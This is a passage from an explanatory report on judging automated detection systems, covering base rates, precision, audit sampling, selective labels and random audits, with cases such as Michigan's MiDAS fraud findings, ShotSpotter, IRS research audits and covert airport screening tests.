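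A correct alert also means only that the camera recognised someone on the list. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, objected that most of the people flagged in the Metropolitan Police's 2025 report were not wanted for arrest. The lists include people such as registered sex offenders, whom officers may stop to check that they are obeying court orders. About half the alerts in the 2026 log led to an arrest, and officers took no action on most of the others. So the system's precision is over 97% at recognising faces, which is what an official means by "highly accurate", but closer to 50% at finding people whom officers then arrest.

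### When nobody knows the base rate

The most serious objection to this arithmetic is that b is usually a guess, because agencies rarely know exactly how many of their claims are wrongful. The National Research Council accepted that nobody knows the base rate in screening, but argued that it can be roughly bounded. The FBI had caught one major spy among the perhaps 100,000 agents it had ever employed. Even if there were ten times as many serious threats in the security agencies as publicly known cases, the base rate would be far below 1%. That bound was enough to judge the polygraph, because the test performs badly at any base rate in that range.

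It is sensible to calculate precision at both ends of a plausible range for the share of claims that are wrongful. Suppose the invented agency has not yet launched its system, and its investigators believe that between 0.5% and 2% of claims are wrongful. With 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, precision is 7.4% at the bottom of the range and 24.6% at the top. The agency should report that it expects between about 7% and 25% of flags to be right, and explain where the 0.5% and 2% came from. Reporting only the midpoint would hide that precision could vary more than threefold.

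Recall and the false positive rate are uncertain too, particularly if they come from a laboratory or a sales demonstration. The National Research Council judged that laboratory studies tend to overestimate the polygraph's accuracy, because real examinations vary much more. If the agency's recall could be between 70% and 90% and its false positive rate between 4% and 6%, the range for precision widens to between 5.5% and 31.5%. Even this wide range rules out any claim that most flags will be right. But it includes values below 10%, so if the agency requires at least one flag in ten to be correct, it needs a better estimate of the base rate before launching the system. It could get one by auditing a random sample of claims.

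Once a system is running, an outsider can check its claimed precision more quickly, without recall or the false positive rate, by comparing the number of flags with the number of wrongful cases. There cannot be more correct flags than wrongful cases, so if the agency flags 57,500 claims and at most 20,000 of all claims are wrongful, at most 35% of the flags can be right. A higher claimed precision must involve either a mistake or a broader definition of wrongdoing.

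### Aiming the system and adding a second check

An agency can reduce wrong flags by screening only a group of claims that are more likely to be wrongful, such as those for an unusually expensive service. Suppose this group contains 100,000 claims, of which 5% are wrongful. Screening only these, with the same recall and false positive rate, produces 4,000 correct flags and 4,750 wrong ones. Precision rises from 13.9% to 45.7%, and the number of honest people flagged falls by nine-tenths. However, the other 5,000 wrongful claims are outside the group, so the agency catches 40% of all wrongful claims instead of 80%.

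The Metropolitan Police also use their cameras this way, and label the great majority of deployments "Crime Hotspot" in their log. The approach is reasonable, but the gain depends on the group really having a higher base rate. If an agency thinks so only because it has investigated that group more heavily in the past, it may just be finding wrongdoing where it has always looked. The gain may also be smaller than calculated if the model already uses the same information, for example by giving expensive claims a higher score.

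A second check can raise precision even more. Suppose a reviewer examines all 57,500 flagged claims and, like the software, catches 80% of the wrongful ones and mistakes 5% of the legitimate ones for wrongful. The reviewer upholds 6,400 correct flags and 2,475 wrong ones, so precision rises to 72.1%. Recall falls to 64%, because the reviewer clears 1,600 wrongful claims.

This works so well because each check multiplies the odds that a claim is wrongful. Before any screening, there is 1 wrongful claim for every 99 legitimate ones. A flag multiplies those odds by recall divided by the false positive rate, which is 80/5, or 16, so they become 16 to 99. The reviewer's agreement multiplies them by 16 again, to 256 to 99, which is a 72.1% chance that the claim is wrongful.

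The second multiplication is valid only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. If the system flags a clinic because its bills contain an unusual code, and the reviewer upholds the flag because of the same code, the review adds very little. Suppose reviewers tend to trust the software, and uphold 90% of the correct flags and half of the wrong ones. Precision rises only to 22.5%. If they uphold every flag, it stays at 13.9%, even though the agency can still say that a person checked every case.

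There is evidence that this happens in police work. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects British police forces, examined retrospective facial recognition, in which officers search for a match to an image they already have. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) relays the findings from the Guardian. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and that they needed to make further enquiries before acting on it. Others did not always look for enough corroboration, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the match and took inappropriate action. The inspectors did not study live cameras, but their report is a good reason not to assume that a human check has the same error rate whether or not the officer has seen the computer's answer.

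An agency can make the checks more independent by using different evidence. For example, Medicare's investigators visit clinics that software flagged for their billing, and they may find an empty building, which the billing data could not have shown. The agency can also hide the risk score from reviewers and mix unflagged cases in with the flagged ones, so that reviewers can't assume every file is suspicious. Sometimes no good second test exists. Doctors can follow a crude screening test with a more accurate one, but the National Research Council found nothing equivalent for the polygraph.

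### When low precision is acceptable

Precision of 13.9% can be acceptable, depending on what happens after a flag. If a clerk only spends two minutes comparing the claim with a tax record, and the claimant never hears about it and gets paid on time, then seven checks for each wrongful claim found may be worthwhile. Checking all 57,500 flagged claims would take about 1,900 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. If each flag instead requires ten hours of investigation, the total is 575,000 hours, and the agency needs more than 300 investigators for a year. If the agency stops payments before investigating, 49,500 honest claimants have to wait for their money, and the harm depends on how the delay affects them.

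The National Research Council similarly said that if agencies used the polygraph to screen employees at all, a failed test should trigger a detailed investigation and should not be grounds for action against the employee. By this standard, the consequences of London's false alerts have mostly been mild. The Metropolitan Police reported that the cameras wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025, and that officers did not stop four of them and spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes.

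A system with poor precision may also deter wrongdoing that it would never catch. The council thought that polygraph screening probably deters some people and prompts others to confess, but it attributed this to people's belief in the test, whatever its accuracy. Officials could also defend the subway scanners and railway cameras as deterrents, but they would need evidence that offences fell, since a lack of catches could equally mean that the system does not work. Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics commissioner, was sceptical of this defence in the railway case. He told reporters that success for police who are trying to catch people "means people being caught", whereas a shop's cameras succeed if shoplifters stay away.

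Reviews get worse when most flags are wrong, even if each review costs little. Axelsson had no experiments on computer security staff, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. At the invented agency, 86% of flags are false. A clerk who has cleared six honest claims in a row is likely to check the seventh less carefully, so the recall of the whole operation may be lower than the 80% measured for the software.

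## Checking a sample of the flagged cases

An agency can estimate its precision, the share of its flags that are right, by investigating a few hundred flags chosen at random. It does not have to guess the base rate, the recall or the false positive rate.

### Setting up the review

The auditor first has to decide which flags the estimate will cover. At the invented agency, it covers all 57,500 flags from one year, including those a clerk dismissed within minutes. If dismissed flags are stored in a separate file and the auditor overlooks them, the system will look better than it is, so the auditor should compare the list of flags with the system's log. The auditor should also check whether the list counts claims or people, because someone with five flagged claims would have five chances of being selected from a list of claims but only one from a list of people.

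The auditor should draw the sample by computer, giving every flag a known chance of selection, because an agency that picks its own files will tend to pick complete and well-documented ones, even with good intentions.

The auditor may also split the flags into groups, or strata, by risk score or region and sample each group separately. Suppose 7,500 of the agency's flags have very high scores and the other 50,000 have lower ones. Reviewers examine 200 from each group and uphold 100 of the high-scoring flags (50%) and 17 of the others (8.5%). Applied to all 57,500 flags, these rates give 3,750 and 4,250 wrongful claims, or 8,000 in total, a precision of 13.9%. Pooling the files without weighting them would give 29% (117 out of 400), because high-scoring flags make up half the sample but only 13% of all flags. The agency also learns that its high-scoring flags are right about half the time,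 which it could not tell from the overall figure.

Before anyone opens a file, the auditor should write down what reviewers must find to uphold a flag, including whether an overpayment is enough or they also need evidence of fraud. If reviewers decide this as they go, they may accept weaker evidence in later files without noticing.

Reviewers should see the claim and the evidence but not the risk score. A second reviewer can judge some of the same files independently, and if the two often disagree, the written standard is probably too vague. The auditor can measure how much the score sways reviewers by showing it to one randomly chosen group, hiding it from another, and comparing how many flags each group upholds.

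### What the auditing standards require

International Standard on Auditing 530 (ISA 530) and its American counterpart, AU-C 530, set rules for financial auditors who test only some of the items in a set of accounts. Most of these rules would also work for a fraud unit that counts its own flagged cases, though neither standard was written for that purpose.

*International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), issued by the Irish audit regulator IAASA, requires auditors to design a sample around its purpose and the population, and to give every item a chance of selection. The sample must be large enough to keep sampling risk acceptably low. Sampling risk is the risk that a sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion than checking every item would. Auditors must investigate the nature and cause of the errors they find and, when testing amounts of money, project those errors to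 the whole population. They may treat an error as a one-off only in extremely rare circumstances, after extra work to show that it is not typical. AU-C 530 has the same core requirements on sample design, sampling risk and projection.

ISA 530 also requires auditors to count an item as an error if they cannot test it, perhaps because the paperwork is lost, and no other test is suitable. A review of flags tests the agency's claim that each flag is right, so a flag should count as unconfirmed if its file has no usable evidence.

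The standards leave the sample size, confidence level and tolerable error to the auditor's judgement. O'Reilly's *AU 350*, a guide for practitioners, notes that both standards cover statistical and non-statistical sampling. An auditor who samples by judgement does not have to calculate a confidence interval, and ISA 530 lists "haphazard" selection among the principal methods. American guidance expects a judgement-based sample to be about as large as a statistical one, but an agency could still follow the standard and be unable to state its margin of error. An agency that makes a public claim about precision needs statistical sampling, in which the auditor selects items at random and uses probability theory to measure the sampling risk.

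### What 400 files can show

Suppose the auditor draws 400 of the agency's 57,500 flags at random and reviewers uphold 56. The estimated precision is 56/400, or 14%. A different 400 files would have given a slightly different answer, and the usual formula for the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share upheld and n is the number of files reviewed. With p = 0.14 and n = 400, the margin is about 3.4 percentage points, so the confidence interval runs from 10.6% to 17.4%. If auditors repeated the review many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true precision. Across all 57,500 flags, this interval gives a range of roughly 6,100 to 10,000 wrongful claims. The true number in the example is 8,000.

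| Files reviewed | Upheld | 95% interval for precision | Wrongful claims among the 57,500 flags |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 14 | 7.2% to 20.8% | 4,100 to 12,000 |
| 400 | 56 | 10.6% to 17.4% | 6,100 to 10,000 |
| 1,600 | 224 | 12.3% to 15.7% | 7,100 to 9,000 |
| 6,400 | 896 | 13.1% to 14.9% | 7,600 to 8,500 |

Checking four times as many files only halves the width of the interval. The total number of flags hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of them. A sample of 400 files would give the same margin of 3.4 points if the agency had five million flags. The formula is unreliable when reviewers uphold very few flags. If they upheld none of the 400, it would give a margin of zero, even though the result would be compatible with a precision of up to about 0.75%.

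The number of files an auditor needs depends on the decision. If the agency had announced that 90% of its flags were right, 100 files would be more than enough to refute that claim, since even the widest interval in the table has an upper limit of about 21%. But to detect a rise in precision from 13% to 15% after a software update, the auditor would need several thousand files from before the update and several thousand from after it.

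We can't estimate how often an AI system's flags are right from hand-picked successes, however many there are. The agency has 8,000 correct flags and could publish one a day for almost 22 years without mentioning a mistake. Even if only 1% of its flags were right, it would still have 575 successes to publish. A list of successes leaves out how many files someone opened to find them, which the reader needs to know.

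### When reviewers confirm too much

The interval accounts only for sampling risk. Non-sampling risk is auditors' term for the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for any other reason, such as misreading the evidence. A larger sample does not reduce it. In a fraud review, several common mistakes make the system look better than it is.

Reviewers can overstate a system's precision by counting people who don't reply as guilty. Suppose they write to all 400 claimants in the sample, and 30% of the 344 who did nothing wrong fail to answer, perhaps because they have moved. If reviewers uphold those flags, they count about 103 honest claimants along with the 56 real cases, and precision appears to be 40% instead of 14%.

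Agencies also tend to close the easy cases first. Suppose that after six months reviewers have closed 250 of the 400 files and upheld 50, which looks like a precision of 20%. The other 150 may still be open because the evidence is thin. If reviewers eventually uphold six of them, the precision across all 400 files is 14%. Until then, the auditor can say only that the final figure will be between 12.5%, if reviewers uphold none of the open flags, and 50%, if they uphold all of them.

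Reviewers may also follow the score, especially if disagreeing with it means extra work. An agency may count a flag as correct because nobody complained, although people cannot dispute an accusation they never hear about.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made several of these mistakes at once. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) could flag a claimant, decide that the person had committed fraud and start collecting money without any employee looking at the case. The system followed chains of fixed rules and did not use machine learning. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Michigan described these rules as "logic trees" and called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

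When an employer's wage records did not match a claimant's reports, MiDAS issued a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen electronic messages had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. If no answer arrived in time, the system recorded that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers also produced a finding of intentional fraud, even if the claimant indicated that the mistake was not deliberate. The software could not assess intent. Penalties were as high as four times the money at issue. The agency told one claimant to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty.

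Some of the mismatches were artificial because the agency often averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could seem to have done both at once. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, records obtained by the Detroit Free Press also pointed to a fault in importing data, so the system often accused people based on incomplete information.

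Michigan later reviewed every fraud finding from the period that the claimant had not appealed. Because the review covered all of these cases, its results have no sampling error. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the results.

| Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
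| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | about 70% |

The better-known figure of 93% comes from the first 22,427 cases, which the agency had finished reviewing by December 2016, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). A random sample that large would have a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point, so chance cannot explain the difference between 93% and 85%. Either the first cases were not typical of the rest, or reviewers later applied a different standard. The population also changed, since the agency described a review of roughly 50,000 cases in May 2017 but had reviewed 62,784 by August.

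The agency said that in most reversals the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. By that account, MiDAS was much better at finding overpayments than at finding fraud. However, an interim report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributed 72% of the reversals in one batch to averaged wages. The agency reversed those cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not. So for many of these claimants, nobody had established whether there was an overpayment.

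The 44% reversal rate for cases with an investigator is still very high, and the court's description of the process helps to explain it. Staff applied the same logic trees as the software, so an unanswered questionnaire led them to the same conclusion. A consulting firm had also advised the agency to send a case to a manager whenever an examiner disagreed with the system's recommendation, which would make it easier to agree. The firm had not recommended leaving decisions entirely to the computer. Investigators may not account for the whole gap between 85% and 44%, because the cases that reached them may have been stronger to begin with.

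Appeals settled only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, and many claimants did not learn of the accusation until the 30-day appeal deadline had passed. The agency later reversed about 70% of the unappealed findings. Counting all of those findings as correct would therefore have overstated the system's accuracy, putting it at 93% or more. A claimant's failure to respond does not show innocence either, since one claimant who had moved house and never answered her questionnaires later admitted the fraud in a court settlement.

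The courts dealt mainly with how the state had treated people. Associated Press (2017) reported that a federal judge ordered Michigan in January 2017 to stop collecting from these claimants until staff had individually reviewed and affirmed the findings. The state then settled that case and agreed to have trained staff review every potential fraud case. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that claimants could seek damages from the state for taking their property without proper notice or a hearing. The lead plaintiff had protested on time, but the agency seized his tax refund before it accepted that he had done nothing wrong. The court ruled on the plaintiffs' allegations without deciding whether all of them were true.

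Michigan agreed to pay $20 million, to be shared among more than 3,000 people, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit found two agency supervisors immune from the claims of the four remaining plaintiffs, because it was not clearly established that the procedures used in those four cases were unlawful. Claims against two contractors were still pending then.

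### ShotSpotter's accuracy and the auditors' figures

Michigan could reopen its files, but a gunshot alert often leaves nothing to check after a few minutes. ShotSpotter uses microphones, software and human listeners to identify gunfire and direct police to it, and its supplier has long advertised an accuracy of 97%. The company calculates this figure by counting the errors that police forces report and treating all other alerts as correct. But officers who reach a street corner and find nothing usually cannot tell whether there was a shot, so they have little reason to report an error. The 97% figure therefore largely reflects how rarely police forces report errors.

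Chicago's inspector general looked at what police found when they responded to ShotSpotter alerts. Police responded to 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021, according to the Columbia Chronicle's *Chicago Inspector General report questions ShotSpotter’s value; ACLU concerned*. They found evidence of a gun-related offence in 4,556 cases (9.1%), and 1,056 alerts (2.1%) led directly to officers stopping someone. An earlier study by the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal group at Northwestern University, found that nearly 86% of police deployments to alerts led to no formal report of any crime (WBEZ, 2024).

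The 9.1% depends on which alerts are counted. Fox News' *Chicago inspector general criticizes $33 million ShotSpotter system amid rise in shootings* (2021) reported 4,556 out of 41,830, which works out to 10.9%. The smaller total probably leaves out alerts for which nobody recorded an outcome. If so, calculating 9.1% means treating a missing record as a failure to find evidence, much as an auditor would under ISA 530.

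Stops are poor confirmation that alerts are right. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* notes evidence that the system had changed how some officers perceive and deal with people in areas where alerts are frequent. If an officer stops someone because the area is known for frequent alerts, the stop does not independently confirm those alerts.

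New York City's comptroller found a similar result in 2024. Of 940 alerts that police answered in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), judged 47 unfounded and could not confirm or rule out the other 771. The police department had been judging the supplier mainly on the shootings it missed. By that measure the system met its 90% target in most of the city, but the measure doesn't count alerts that send officers to places where they find nothing.

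The company replies that an alert without physical evidence may still have been a real gunshot, since people who fire guns leave quickly and witnesses may not talk. This is a fair objection to reading the Chicago figure as proof that 91% of alerts were false. But the same uncertainty applies to the 97% figure, because an alert that nobody could confirm can't be counted as correct either. In New York, the share of alerts that were really gunfire could have been anywhere from 13%, if none of the unsettled alerts were shots, to 95%, if all were.

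A better test would use sounds whose cause is known. Police could safely fire guns and set off fireworks at times they do not disclose to the company, then count how many of each produced an alert. That would show how well the system distinguishes gunshots from other bangs, although its precision on the street would also depend on how common each sound is there. But the auditors' figures are more useful to a police chief deciding whether the alerts are worth officers' time, because an officer who finds no casings, victim or witness can do very little, even if the shot was real.

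### Whether scanning everything makes sampling unnecessary

Some advocates of AI argue that auditors should rely less on sampling now that software can examine every transaction. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2026) promises "orders of magnitude improvement" in detecting fraud compared with the sampling that most audits use. The evidence is an experiment in *Enhanced Government Financial Oversight* (Petriashvili, 2026) on 1,000 real payments by the US Army Corps of Engineers, worth about $12 million. A spreadsheet formula labelled 68 of the payments fraudulent according to nine warning signs, such as round amounts or payments at weekends. Three kinds of audit sample, each of 62 payments, contained 8, 8 and 10 of these. A machine learning model that scanned all 1,000 payments found all 68.

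The argument is right about one thing. A sample of 62 will miss most individual frauds among 1,000 payments, because it misses most payments of every kind. If the aim is to find as many suspicious payments as possible, it makes sense to scan them all. (The gain here was about sevenfold to ninefold, which is less than one order of magnitude.)

But auditors use samples mainly to estimate how much error the accounts contain, and the experiment did not test that use fairly. The random sample contained labelled payments worth about $240,000. Petriashvili compared this with the $300,000 of error that the audit would tolerate, and concluded that an auditor could in good faith have approved the accounts. Auditing standards require the auditor to project the sample's errors onto all the payments before making that comparison. The sample was 62 of 1,000 payments, so the projected error is about $3.9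 million. The true total was $548,537, so the sample was much too small to measure the amount well, but no auditor could have ignored the projection.

The model's perfect score is also weaker than it looks, because nobody investigated whether any of the 68 payments was fraudulent. The model had only learned to reproduce the formula's labels, and the 1,000 payments included its training data. On the payments held back for testing, Petriashvili reports an accuracy of 91.2%, a precision of 87.4% and a recall of 83.9%. These figures are consistent only if about 31% of the test payments carried a fraud label, compared with 6.8% of the full dataset. They also imply a false positive rate of about 5.5%. At a base rate of 1%, the model's precision would be roughly 13%, almost the same as the invented agency's.

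The invented agency already scans all 1,000,000 of its claims, but it has to investigate flags to discover that six out of seven are wrong. With 57,500 flags, a random sample is the affordable way to do this. Petriashvili suggests using AI to pick out transactions for conventional auditors to examine. This is a sensible division of labour if the auditors also examine a random sample of the flags, and check some of the payments the scan passed to find out what it missed.

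## Estimating what the system missed

The invented agency can estimate how many of its flags are right by reviewing some of them. To calculate recall, the share of all wrongful claims that the system flags, it also needs to know how many of the 942,500 claims that the system passed were wrongful. Recall is 80% if the system missed 2,000 wrongful claims, but 10% if it missed 72,000. The 57,500 flags would look the same in both cases, so the agency could not tell which figure is right even if it reviewed every flag perfectly.

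### Why old investigations are a poor test

The agency could test its system on cases that investigators have already settled, but this would leave out the cases they never opened. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome of a case. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes it as a selection bias in which past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned for trial, so a model that predicts missed court dates can learn only from people whom judges released. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists financial auditing, policing and content moderation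 among other fields with this problem.

Suppose 8,400 of the agency's 10,000 wrongful claims follow schemes its investigators know, and the other 1,600 follow a scheme nobody has ever investigated. A model trained on past cases flags 8,000 of the familiar claims and none of the others. On old cases its recall appears to be 95%, but its true recall is 80%. If the agency then investigates only what the model flags, it will never examine a claim that follows the unfamiliar scheme, and the next version of the model will miss the same scheme. If the developers also label every uninvestigated claim as honest, they will train the model to treat the unfamiliar scheme as a sign of honesty.

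A statistician can try to correct for this by giving extra weight to investigated cases that resemble uninvestigated ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two assumptions that make a single answer possible. Among cases with the same recorded details, whether a case was checked must be unrelated to its outcome, and every kind of case must have had some chance of being checked. Fraud investigations tend to break both assumptions, because investigators follow tip-offs that never reach the database and ignore some kinds of claim altogether.

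De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that standard corrections often fail even if the data include everything the experts knew. They suggest using decisions on which experts consistently agree to fill in some of the missing outcomes. That could work where the experts are right, but investigators can also agree because they have all overlooked the same scheme. A random sample avoids this problem because chance alone determines which claims investigators open.

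### Sampling the claims that the system passed

Suppose auditors draw 1,000 of the 942,500 unflagged claims at random, investigate each one fully and find 2 wrongful. That is 0.2%, which suggests about 1,900 missed claims and a recall of 81%. But an estimate based on two cases is very uncertain. The usual margin-of-error formula gives a lower limit below zero here, so the auditors need an exact method. The upper limit, about 0.72%, is the rate of wrongdoing at which a sample of 1,000 would contain two or fewer wrongful claims only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit, about 0.02%, is the rate at which it would contain two or more only 2.5% of the time.

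| Unflagged claims checked | Wrongful claims found | 95% interval for all missed claims | Recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 2 | 230 to 6,800 | 54% to 97% |
| 10,000 | 21 | 1,200 to 3,000 | 73% to 87% |

With the smaller sample, the agency cannot tell an excellent system from one that misses almost half of all wrongdoing. The larger sample is much more useful, but investigating it at ten hours per claim would take 100,000 hours, more than a year's work for 50 investigators. Of the claims they investigated, 9,979 would turn out to be legitimate.

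Both ranges also treat the 8,000 correct flags as a known number. If the agency estimated it by reviewing 400 flags, the true number could be between 6,100 and 10,000. Combining the extremes of both estimates gives a recall between about 67% and 89%, even with the larger sample.

If a sample contains no wrongful claims, auditors can use the "rule of three". With 95% confidence, the true rate is at most about 3 divided by the number of claims checked. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no wrongful claims among n is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Finding none in a sample of 1,000 is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or about 2,800 missed claims, and shows only that recall is at least about 74%. An official could truthfully announce that "an independent check of 1,000 cleared claims found no fraud" even if the system missed a quarter of the fraud. At the invented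 agency, about one in eight samples of this size would contain no wrongful claims.

Auditors can estimate the number of missed cases more precisely, with the same number of investigations, by sampling more heavily from claims that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 42,500 of the unflagged claims have fairly high scores and contain 1,500 of the missed cases, while the other 900,000 contain 500. If the auditors take 2,700 of their 10,000 claims from the first group and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling, the margin of error for the total falls by about a third. They still need to take most of the sample from the low-scoring claims, partly because a type of scheme that the model cannot detect will usually score low.

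### Random audits of taxpayers and benefit claimants

Some governments run permanent programmes of random audits. The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), uses its National Research Program to estimate the "tax gap", the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. Examiners check randomly chosen returns almost line by line, whereas ordinary audits concentrate on a few suspicious items. The IRS also uses the results to train the model that helps select returns for ordinary audits, which partly protects that model against selective labels.

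These audits are a burden on people who have done nothing wrong. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) found that 53% of the random audits in the programme's files for 2006 to 2014 raised the tax due by less than $200. Taxpayers may see such an audit as unfair, and some research suggests that it can make them less compliant afterwards.

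The programme shrank from about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 to around 14,000 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). The IRS expects AI to make up for some of the loss. For 2021, a model scored returns for risk, and the IRS drew two samples. Every return in the population had some chance of being selected for the first sample, of 1,500, so its results can represent the whole population. The second contained 2,500 returns for which the model predicted a large change in tax, so on its own it would make cheating look far more common than it is.

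A better design can't fully replace the missing audits. The sample used to include more than 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and now includes fewer than 500. All else equal, that more than doubles the margin of error for this group. The IRS also adopted the new method before evaluating it. GAO found that by August 2025 the IRS had documented much of how the models work, but officials had said in May that work on a process for validating them was on hold.

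Random audits can also miss wrongdoing in the returns they cover. To allow for this, the IRS compares examiners who have audited similar returns, estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found in every audit, and adds the difference. For 2014 to 2016, this raised its estimate of tax that individuals underreported from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. Almost half of the final figure is therefore an estimate of underreporting that no examiner found. GAO reported that IRS officials did not know whether the adjustment was too high or too low. It is too low if every examiner overlooks the same trick, and it may be too high if some examiners wrongly accuse people. In one trial, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers found different problems from those the programme's usual examiners found in the same returns, so the adjustment may well miss a lot of underreporting among these taxpayers.

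The same weakness could affect the invented agency. If its reviewers overlook half of the wrongdoing in both flagged and unflagged claims, the estimate of recall does not change, because the counts of caught and missed wrongdoing both fall by half. But reviewers may do better on flagged claims if they can use the risk score to decide where to look. If they find all of the wrongdoing in flagged claims but only half in unflagged ones, 21 cases in a sample of 10,000 imply about 4,000 missed claims and a recall of 67%, not 80%.

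The results of random audits also arrive late. The IRS's projection of a $696 billion tax gap for 2022 still rests partly on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016 (Johnson, *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*). An update due in autumn 2025 did not appear on time, and *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (Bell, 2026) reported another delay in September 2026. Until new audits replace the old ones, the IRS is mostly assuming that people cheat at the same rate as a decade ago.

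Britain's Department for Work and Pensions estimates benefit fraud and error every year by checking random samples of claims in payment, though it doesn't sample every benefit each year. Officers check each claimant's circumstances and evidence. The department estimated that it overpaid £9.5 billion in the year to March 2025, or 3.3% of benefit spending. It attributed about two-thirds of this to fraud and the rest to mistakes by claimants or officials. People in the sample have to answer questions and produce documents such as bank statements, and they can lose their benefit if they don't respond. Like Michigan's unemployment agency, the department counts some of those who don't respond as fraud cases, so the fraud figure partly reflects who cooperates.

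The samples come from claims in payment, so they show what got past the department's earlier checks. To calculate the recall of those checks, an auditor would also have to count the wrongful claims that staff had already stopped.

### Choosing audits that both catch and measure

If an agency audits only the riskiest cases, it catches more but learns little about the rest. Henderson and colleagues, who worked with the IRS, looked for a way to avoid this tradeoff. They tested different methods of choosing 600 returns a year from a pool of more than 10,000 that the IRS had already audited at random. Each method could use the audit results only after a one-year delay, as in practice, and was also used to estimate the average underpayment across the whole pool.

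| Method | Extra tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Choose at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Choose the highest predicted amounts | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mix the highest amounts with some random choices | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

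Bias is how far the estimates were from the truth on average, and spread (the standard deviation) is how much they varied between repeated runs. Adaptive Bin Sampling, which the researchers invented, groups returns by the amount of unpaid tax that a model predicts. It selects returns at random within each group, but selects more from the high-risk groups. Because every return has a known chance of selection, the researchers can weight the results. A return with a 1 in 2 chance counts as 2 returns, and one with a 1 in 100 chance counts as 100. The weighting removes the bias in principle, and the method still found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random audits did.

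The disadvantage is the spread of the estimates, since a few low-risk returns with large weights can move any one of them a lot. In a single year, the biased mixture of high-risk and random audits would probably have come closer to the truth. Henderson and colleagues still consider an estimate unacceptable for many public purposes if it isn't guaranteed to be unbiased. Their position makes practical sense because an agency can calculate the spread and reduce it with more audits, but it can't measure the bias without the random sample it was trying to avoid.

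The experiment was also easier than real life because each method could audit about 6% of the pool, a far larger share than the IRS audits. The principle is still useful for the invented agency, which could reserve some investigations for unflagged claims, give every claim a known chance of selection and keep most of its staff on flagged ones.

### Planting test cases

Random samples are almost useless when the offence is extremely rare. An airport could search 100,000 passengers at random without finding a bomb, whether its checkpoints work or not. Evaluators can instead plant cases and count how many the system catches. For payment systems, GAO suggests that managers fabricate invoices that contain errors or exceed a limit, then check whether staff and software flag, reject or approve them. The testers know the right answer in advance, and they don't have to investigate any honest claimants.

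The best-known results come from US airports. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The detection rate was about 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 12%. One tester set off an alarm, but the officer who then patted him down missed a fake explosive taped to his back. The department's inspector general, John Roth, later told Congress that the technology, the procedures and the staff had all failed. In 2017 ABC News reported that the failure rate in new tests was still around 80%.

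These tests covered the whole checkpoint, including its staff, which is an advantage over testing a scanner in a laboratory. But testers hide weapons on purpose, while many of the owners of the more than 6,600 guns that officers found at checkpoints in 2024 had forgotten they were carrying them. The detection rate is therefore likely to be lower for planted weapons than for those ordinary passengers carry, so the tests do not show that 96% of all weapons got through.

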